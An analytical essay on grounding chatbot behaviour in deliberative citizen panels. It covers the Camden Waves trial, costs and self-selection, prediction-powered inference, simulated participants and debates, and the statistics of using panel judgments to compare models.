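The idea developed from earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a system that Bakker and colleagues built in 2022, in which a reward model predicted whether each person would approve of a statement. They used these predictions to train a language model to write statements that most people would accept. This is close to how developers train chatbots, except that the aim is agreement within one group.

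In the 2023 experiment, the revised statements mentioned dissenting views, but support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. The model may not have caused this, because majorities often win people over in ordinary discussions too. But a developer that turned such statements into principles would need to check whether a better argument had persuaded the minority or the statements had merely mentioned its views politely.

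Chinchilla is very old by the standards of language models, and a current model would probably write better statements, but whether a model should write them at all is a separate question. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between using AI to find agreement among things people have already said and using it to generate a consensus statement. They think generating a statement risks replacing deliberation, since people benefit from having to justify their views to each other.

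### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves, a €1 million programme led by the British think tank Demos, tests whether technology can help councils involve more people in deliberation. It alternates between short contributions from many people and longer discussions among a few, instead of putting everyone on one large panel. Its first trial, in the London borough of Camden, was about adult social care. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases between September 2025 and March 2026.

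1. More than 1,200 residents said online what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. They also saw other people's answers and could agree or disagree.
2. The Sortition Foundation, which selects panels by lot, chose 50 people from nearly 800 volunteers. Of these, 41 attended three online sessions, where they heard from experts and proposed actions.
3. More than 550 residents commented on a summary of the results so far.
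4. Thirty of the 41 panel members returned for another 12 hours of learning and discussion. They wrote expectations for individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the government, which received between 83% and 97% support.

The delivery budget was £31,500, or about £770 for each of the 41 panel members. This excludes the evaluation and staff costs at Camden and Demos, so it isn't comparable to Climate Assembly UK's cost of £4,800 per member.

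The first phase involved less deliberation than the last, despite having many more participants. Residents in the first phase spent an average of 11 minutes each, or about 220 hours in total, while the 30 people in the last phase spent about 360 hours. A developer could use the same arrangement to collect difficult cases from many users and have a panel decide them, as long as it didn't describe the users as having deliberated.

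Camden faced a real version of the problem with 100 ideas when its panel proposed 142 actions, which staff condensed to 71. Members discussed these in four ten-minute rounds on PSi, an audio platform that repeatedly mixes people into new groups and drops the ideas with the fewest votes. A single group going through all 71 ideas in those 40 minutes would have had 34 seconds for each. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that the resulting ranking lacked depth and describes it as only an early step. The council had more confidence in the panel's ranking of ten broad priorities, which a larger share of the members had discussed.

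PSi was supposed to reduce the need for facilitators, but Camden still needed people to run the sessions and concluded that the format was "not fit for our purpose". Camden held the last phase on Zoom.

In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a member of the team compares conversations that had a trained facilitator with ones that participants ran themselves. Some groups without a facilitator began in silence but improved with practice, and 83% to 93% of participants said they had been able to share their views. But quieter people still said little, and several participants thought the 10-to-15-minute discussions were too long.

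Relationships also depended on how people met. Participants had started with their cameras on, so they could remember each other when they moved to audio. Demos considers this crucial, and several participants would have preferred video throughout. These are a facilitator's observations, not experimental results, but they suggest that relationships can suffer when organisers remove both the facilitator and video.

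Participants didn't always use the extra tools they were offered. Very few people in Camden used KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a set of trusted documents. Some said they didn't have time, and others didn't find it useful. In Meta's 2025 forum, 56.5% of participants used a similar chatbot, which was available before the event.

### How cheap is an extra participant?

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI makes much larger deliberations possible, because each extra participant adds little cost compared with the fixed costs of traditional deliberation. They describe how language models could prompt people to reflect on their views, summarise thousands of contributions, and moderate discussions. The extra cost per participant is then for computing, and they report that the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold each year.

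This is convincing for summarising and moderating, but members' time costs money however cheap the software is. Enríquez and colleagues themselves say that people lose the benefits of deliberation if they rush the work of understanding each other and changing their minds.

Suppose software reduces the cost per member from £2,000 to £500, including pay, but each panel still has fixed costs of £100,000. With £1 million, a developer could run one panel of 1,800 people instead of 450. If g is five points, this would reduce the margin only from 10.8 to 10.1 points, because group effects would cause nearly all the remaining error. Spending the same money on four panels of 300 would reduce it to 5.7 points. A lower cost per member is therefore most useful when the developer also runs more panels, and lower fixed costs could help even more.

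A developer also has to read what all these people say, and this is where language models save the most labour. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how fairly 18 models summarised public opinion. The researchers collected 300 written opinions on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs and AI. They had 4,500 other people write their own opinions and rate how well a summary represented those opinions. They used these ratings to train a small scoring model, which then checked each summary against every opinion it was based on.

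To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for how AI changes people's lives.

The researchers also used software to look for opinions with unusual content. On tariffs, these scored 0.03 lower than other opinions, and on AI they scored 0.04 lower. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was at most 0.002, so the gap wasn't just a result of comparing a small group with a large one.

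The two methods identified very different people. Some who thought they were in the minority had fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. Others had highly unusual views without realising it, such as one person who thought tariffs would encourage discussions about race. A developer that checked only whether summaries included well-known minority positions would overlook both groups.

The gaps are modest, and the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the study may understate the problem in real discussions, because everyone in it had written down an opinion. A panel member who is interrupted or says nothing gives a model even less evidence of their view.

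More contributions didn't make the summaries much better, and average scores levelled off after about 100 opinions. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge the problem with minority views and cite the study as evidence that the order of the opinions also matters. But the study's current text reports no meaningful effect of order, so the case for worrying about minority views is stronger than the case for worrying about order.

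A developer could summarise opinions in batches of 100, but a view that 1% of people hold would then appear about once per batch and might disappear from every summary. A safer method would be to list every distinct argument with the number of people who made it, and to ask the people who made the rare ones whether the summary includes their point. Camden also had staff check the software's analysis, because it was less reliable than they had expected. Checking takes time, but much less than reading everything from scratch.

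### More people, same self-selection

None of these designs brings in people who decline the invitation. Suppose 45% of the public wants a chatbot to write the daughter's letter, but supporters accept at 5% and opponents at 3%. Supporters then make up 57.7% of the pool. A panel of 40 drawn at random from this pool has about a 13% chance of starting with a majority against writing the letter, as the public has. A panel of 1,000 has almost no chance of this, and its size makes the wrong result look more certain.

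Splitting those 1,000 people into ten independent panels doesn't help, because the panels all come from the same pool. Repeating a small panel every year has the same problem unless different kinds of people begin to accept the invitation.

Camden's panel shows how self-selection can persist through several stages. Anyone in the borough could take part in the first phase, and 67% of those who did were women. The lottery for the panel then drew only from people who had taken part and volunteered to do more. Quotas made the panel broadly representative on the traits Camden measured, but couldn't add residents who had ignored the original advert.

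Going online can change who takes part. Some of Camden's panel members said they could join only because the meetings were online, while others found the technology a barrier. Using AI to run the discussion may also bias who takes part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A developer that used AI facilitators for a panel about chatbots might therefore put off sceptics, whose objections it most needs to hear.

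Chang and colleagues say that the results of Meta's 2023 forum generalise to each country's population. This is a strong claim, since only 9.4% of the people interviewed took part, and YouGov had drawn its interviewees from people who had already signed up to answer surveys. The control group can't reveal the resulting bias, because everyone in it had also expressed interest in the forum. But YouGov had interviewed another 10,868 people who hadn't expressed interest. If the first survey asked them about AI, comparing their answers with the participants' would cost very little and could reveal more about self-selection than adding another thousand volunteers.

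## Predicting a panel's judgment on cases it never saw

Even a generous budget buys only a few thousand panel judgments, and a popular chatbot receives far more requests than that every hour. A developer therefore has to choose which requests a panel sees and infer what it would have decided about the rest. A model can predict those decisions from the ones the panel has made, or it can simulate the members and their discussion.

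### Choosing the cases

Crowd labels are a cheap way to find contested requests. If ten crowdworkers label each of 10,000 requests at 60p a label, the developer pays £60,000 and can rank the requests by how evenly people split. Ten labels give only a rough ranking, because about one in nine requests that divide the public evenly will still come out at 8 to 2 or more lopsided. An even split can also mean that people disagree about an answer's length, which can be settled without legal advice. Asking crowdworkers for a one-line reason would help identify these cases.

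A developer can use the principles in the constitution to find conflicts that the crowd overlooks. A judge model can compare two answers under each principle separately, and the developer can pick requests where different principles favour different answers. With 75 principles and 1.4p per comparison, this costs about £1 per request. The results depend on how the judge model interprets each principle, so this method will miss a conflict if the model uses only one interpretation of a word like "autonomy".

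If a panel judges only contested requests, the developer can't tell how well a model predicts its views on the others. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests are contested. The model's prediction of how often the panel would want the chatbot to decline is 10 percentage points too high on those and 1 point too high on the other 8,000, so its average error is 2.8 points. If the panel judges 200 contested requests and 100 ordinary ones, a plain average of the errors is 7 points. The developer can correct this by averaging the errors within each group, then weighting the two averages by each group's share of all requests, 20% and 80%. The same kind of correction works for any method of choosing cases, as long as every request had some known chance of reaching the panel.

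The overall average is most precise when the number of cases from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the model's errors in it. If there are 2,000 contested requests with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 8,000 ordinary ones with a standard deviation of 0.2, a panel with time for 300 cases should take about 115 contested requests and 185 ordinary ones. Each contested request is two and a half times as likely to be chosen, but most of the sample is still ordinary requests because there are four times as many of them. A developer that mainly wants guidance on contested requests should send more of those and accept a less precise average.

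### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. A developer could use it to estimate how many of 100,000 requests involving family conflict a panel would want the chatbot to decline.

1. A model predicts the panel's decision on all 100,000 requests. It predicts "decline" for 54% of them.
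2. The panel judges 300 requests chosen at random. The model's predictions turn out to be wrong for 30 of these. In 21 cases it predicted "decline" and the panel disagreed, and in 9 it was the other way round.
3. The model therefore predicted "decline" 12 times too often in 300 cases, or 4 points too often.
4. The developer subtracts 4 points from 54% and gets an estimate of 50%.

If f is the model's prediction and y is the panel's decision, each counted as 1 for "decline" and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

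(average of f over all N requests) − (average of f − y over the n judged requests),

and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N).

Without the model, the margin of error for 300 cases and an even split is 1.96 × √(0.25/300), or about 5.7 points. The model is wrong a tenth of the time, so the variance of its errors is about 0.10. With 100,000 predictions the second term is negligible, so the margin falls to 1.96 × √(0.10/300), or about 3.6 points. Getting the same precision without predictions would take 750 judged cases. If one group of ten decides each case, the extra 450 decisions would cost about £522,000 at the earlier price of £1,160 each. The 100,000 predictions would cost £1,400 at 1.4p each.

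The saving depends on the model being right very often. At 70% accuracy, this version of the method gives a worse estimate than the 300 judgments alone. A later version multiplies the predictions by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic scores for AI output, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. With the best λ, the estimate is also at least as precise as one from human judgments alone, and its variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and judgments.

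| Model's accuracy | Margin at full weight | Worth this many judged cases | Margin at the best weight | Worth this many judged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 points | 1,500 | 2.5 points | 1,580 |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 750 | 3.4 points | 830 |
| 80% | 5.1 points | 375 | 4.5 points | 470 |
| 70% | 6.2 points | 250 | 5.2 points | 360 |

The table assumes 300 judged cases, an even split, unlimited predictions, and errors that are equally common in both directions. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately a model predicts a deliberating panel's decisions on chatbot requests. The closest evidence is from CoVal, whose rubric scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as participants' average rankings. At that accuracy, 300 judged cases combined with optimally weighted predictions would give an estimate about as precise as 400 judged cases alone.

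Contested requests are also the hardest to predict. A model can easily predict that a panel would allow a request for a birthday card and refuse one for a forged will. A developer that chooses cases on which the crowd splits will exclude these easy ones, so accuracy on the remaining cases will probably be lower than a general benchmark suggests.

For this method to work, the judged requests have to come from the same distribution as the rest, or the developer has to correct for how it chose them, as in the example above. The developer also has to measure the model's errors on judgments the model wasn't trained on. Training on 150 of the panel's cases and measuring errors on the other 150 would give a margin of 5.1 points at 90% accuracy, barely better than using all 300 without a model. Statisticians often avoid this loss by dividing the data into several parts, training on all but one and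 measuring errors on the part left out, then repeating until every part has been left out once.

### What the correction leaves out

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average of a model's predictions, but it doesn't correct the individual predictions. In the example, the model is still wrong about some 10,000 of the 100,000 requests, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. A reward model trained on the predictions would be trained on those errors too. The errors may well be concentrated in one kind of request, such as those involving a dying relative, in which case the reward model could learn them as a general rule for such requests.

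Correcting each theme separately would help, but it leaves few of the panel's cases for each one. If the 300 cases cover ten themes equally, each theme has 30, and the margin of error for one theme is about 11 percentage points even at 90% accuracy.

The method also does not make a panel more representative, because it treats the panel's judgments as the truth. If self-selection has made the members 12.5 points too favourable to persuasive letters, the corrected estimate will be too favourable by the same amount, but with a smaller margin. The 3.6-point margin applies only to what this panel would decide and leaves out variation between panels. If group effects shift a panel's decisions on all cases together, with a standard deviation of five points, as assumed earlier, the margin that includes this variation is 11.3 points without predictions and 10.4 with them. A developer in that position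 would gain more from a second panel than from a better model.

### Simulating the members

A simulated participant is a language model that answers as a particular person would. If the simulations were accurate enough, a developer could put any number of new requests to the simulated panel without inviting the participants back.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions, and they also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. A model then received what one person had said and tried to predict that person's answers to questions it hadn't seen. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. These are its results on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of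 social attitudes.

| Method | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and politics predicted that person's answers hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding a two-hour interview made the predictions much better. No simulation could be expected to reach 100%, because people are inconsistent themselves. Researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, which can make modest results look impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes scores of 86% for interviews plus surveys and 74% for demographics, both from an earlier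 version of Park and colleagues' study. By the same calculation, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% in the current version.

Even the best simulations that Park and colleagues built with Claude produced opinions less varied than the real participants'. They also exaggerated the effects of five experiments, by a median factor of 4.9. Interviews didn't help predict how people would behave in economic games with real money. An interview may not reveal whether people act more or less generously than they talk.

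Other tests with rich personal data have gone less well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building "digital twins" of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins reproduced most of the group-level effects in the original tests, but in one task they always made the textbook choice, which real people made only about 30% of the time. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported 19 new studies of the same people, with 164 outcomes. On a scale where random answers scored 0.629, twins with all the personal data scored 0.748, twins with only demographics scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

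Across people, the average correlation between a twin's answer and that of the person it modeled was 0.20. Peng and colleagues also calculated that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, even though there were far more than ten twins. By the same measure, the average from a random panel of 40 would be more accurate.

Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap between these results. Park and colleagues removed questions that repeated the interview, but many of the rest were about work, religion and politics, which people had discussed at length. The new studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Requests to a chatbot are probably more like these subjects, since few people will have told an interviewer what they think about letters to dying mothers. Prediction is easier when the interview covers the subject.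 Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and hiring foreign workers, and a model predicted their stated positions on two such policies with 82% accuracy.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked how many real participants the twins could replace if researchers corrected the twins' answers with prediction-powered inference. They reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. The number of participants the twins can replace depends on how well they predict who will answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. The median correlation was 0.028, which would improve the precision of a 1,000-person study by less than adding one more person would. The highest was 0.26, equivalent to adding about 72 people.

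One experiment tested framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words. The twins reproduced the effect well, with a standardised size of 0.94 against 0.76 for people, but the correlation between their answers and those of the individuals they simulated was 0.003. A simulated panel could therefore give a convincing overall result without indicating who disagrees.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the subject explained the weak predictions by using questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22. In all three model families, newer models came closer to the human averages, but in one family the newer model was slightly worse at telling individuals apart.

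These correlations compare people answering the same question, but a developer who wants to extend a panel's decisions to new requests needs a model that can compare requests. A model might be very bad at predicting which panel members distrust chatbots and still predict fairly well that the panel will be stricter about a dying mother than a healthy one. The twin studies are therefore strong evidence against replacing panel members with models, but much weaker evidence against using models to predict the decisions of a panel that has already met.

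### Simulating the discussion

All of these tests concern what people think now. A panel is valuable because it shows what people think after learning and discussion, so a simulation also has to predict how their views change. Goyal and colleagues found that this change isn't the same for everyone.

The most direct test uses a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) took 498 real records from the poll's first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. For each of six language models, they created 498 agents, giving each one a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Each agent stated its position, read summaries of both sides' arguments and stated its position again. The agents then debated for three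 rounds in 83 groups of six.

In a control called a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke for three rounds but saw only their own earlier statements. If agents change their minds in debate because they respond to each other's statements, the two conditions should produce different final positions. The table gives the share of agents taking a side who favoured resuming construction.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
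|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping. This happened even though each model correctly identified the real recommendation when the researchers asked directly. Only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started close enough to the real panel that chance could explain the difference.

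A developer who assumed that nobody would change sides would have been wrong by 2.2 points, while the best simulated debate was wrong by 10.1. That forecast would have worked partly by luck, because the real panel did change. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, and support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, but opposition grew almost in proportion. The same forecast would have failed badly in the Japanese poll on pensions.

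Debates and monologues ended within nine points of each other for every model, so much of the change didn't depend on hearing anyone else. The researchers then gave agents an argument against their position and varied only its label. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 18% changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant and 34% when it was attributed to an expert. With no source, 75% changed sides, and 93% did when it was presented as the agent's own previous statement. In all six models, an argument attributed to another participant persuaded fewer agents than the same argument without a source.

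A developer can't judge a simulated panel by how thoughtful its debates look. In a related experiment on eight other Korean policy questions, Jang and colleagues had two language models score the discussions on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to others. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as groups with many changes of mind.

The Shin-Kori test put the models at some disadvantage. The agents had only three short rounds, while the real panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators. The researchers gave each agent only five facts about the person it represented and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Agents built from two-hour interviews might start closer to the real panel, though it is less clear why they would influence each other more. A single poll on nuclear power in Korea also can't show how well simulations would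 do on other subjects.

Evidence from real people who talked to a chatbot instead of a group is more encouraging. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans state their views on some of 65 proposals, discuss them with one of six chatbots for about ten minutes, and state their views again. The proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, and 34 of them were about how chatbots should behave. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. A control group that talked to the chatbots about travel showed no such pattern.

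The spread of opinion fell in the deliberative polls but rose slightly after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls and didn't narrow after the chats. Information and arguments, which a chatbot can supply, may account for much of the average shift, while meeting people from the other side may bring opinions closer. If so, chatbot conversations might help predict which first reactions are likely to change, and so which cases to send to a panel. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to reproduce the polls' results, because a model could achieve the same shift in opinion by very different means.

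The evidence supports using detailed personal data to roughly predict people's current opinions, mainly on subjects close to ones they have already talked about. It doesn't yet support predicting how a particular group would change its mind.

### Prediction and participation

Supporters of simulated deliberation usually present it as an addition to real panels. Organisers could use it to train facilitators or test an agenda before paying 100 people to follow it. In an emergency, officials could run a simulated discussion within minutes and ask affected communities to respond to it, whereas a real panel would take months. A small town or a school class might never be able to afford a real panel, so its alternative to a simulation would be no deliberation.

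Simulations are more promising for finding arguments than for predicting votes. In Jang and colleagues' policy debates, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Suppose a simulated discussion of the mother's will brings up a daughter who gave up her job to nurse her mother. The organisers can then invite a family carer as a witness, and the real members can decide how much her experience should count. If the argument turns out to be irrelevant, raising it does little harm. Jang and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether such arguments cover the range that real people would raise.

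Critics object that a prediction, however accurate, is not participation. A simulated member hasn't agreed to anything, can't object that the question is badly framed, and won't tell her neighbours why she changed her mind. Lafont's objection to real panels applies even more strongly to simulated ones, because nobody has heard the reasons. Jang and colleagues conclude from their results that simulated participants shouldn't stand in for the public in policy decisions.

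The objection doesn't rule out methods that extend a real panel's decisions, such as a reward model, even though these also predict judgments that nobody has made. A developer that extends a panel's decisions from 300 requests to 100,000 can point to the real people who made the 300 and go back to them when a prediction looks wrong. Judges' clerks and civil servants do something similar when they apply a decision to cases that the people who made it never considered. A developer that simulates the panel from the start has no decision to extend, and calling the result "what the public thinks" would also claim a kind of consent that nobody gave.

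A middle option between these two is to simulate people who actually served on a panel. A developer could interview each panel member for two hours, then use simulations based on the interviews to vote on new requests. Park and colleagues paid their participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so the interviews would add relatively little to the cost of a panel. The members would at least have met and deliberated, but most people who agree to serve on a panel wouldn't expect a company to keep voting in their name for years. The developer would need their explicit consent and should let them check a sample of their simulated votes.

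In Ravi and colleagues' system, users draft a policy, see how much support the model predicts from each of the 90 interviewees, and can click on a person to hear recorded excerpts from the interview. In a small trial with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support. A developer's staff could likewise use a panel's recordings to check whether the reasons members gave apply to a new request.

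### Keeping the judgments as a test

A developer can also use the panel's judgments to compare models instead of training on them. Comparing models takes much less data than training a reward model, because a few hundred cases are enough to show which of two models matches the panel's decisions more often.

Suppose the current chatbot agrees with the panel on 75% of cases and a new version on 80%. If each model answered a different set of cases, the developer would need about 1,090 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same cases is far more efficient, because the cases on which both are right or both are wrong drop out of the comparison. The number needed is then about

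n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²,

where δ is the difference to be detected and d is the share of cases on which exactly one of the models agrees with the panel. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If only the new model is right in 10% of cases and only the old one in 5%, then d is 15%, δ is 5 points, and n is about 470.

| Share of cases where exactly one model agrees with the panel | Cases needed to detect a 5-point difference |
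|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 30% | 940 |

If one group of ten decided each case, the £520,000 panel in the earlier example could decide 450 cases, which is almost enough when d is 15%. If the whole panel decided every case, it could decide only 45, and the developer could reliably detect only differences of 16 points or more.

One group's decision is less reliable than the whole panel's, which weakens the test. Suppose a group decides a random one in five cases the opposite way from most groups. A true difference of 5 points between the models then looks like 3 points, and the developer needs about 1,300 cases, or three panels' worth. Having three groups judge every case and following the majority would reduce the share of wrong decisions to about 10%. The test would then need only 750 cases but 2,250 group decisions, so giving each group different cases is cheaper.

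Agreement with the majority can also be a crude score. If a panel split 52 to 48 on whether to write the daughter's letter, a model that chose the less popular side has not clearly failed. The developer could instead score each answer by the share of members who supported it, or let members approve more than one answer. When the panel has written conditions for an answer, such as leaving out guilt and urgency, a person or a judge model can check whether the answer meets them.

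The test stays useful only if the cases stay out of training. Even then, if a developer tries dozens of versions and keeps whichever scores best, some of the improvement will come from luck on those particular cases. The developer could hold back a third of the cases until the final choice, and have each new panel replace the oldest ones. It should also publish a few retired cases so outsiders can see what the panel decided and whether the chatbot now follows that decision.
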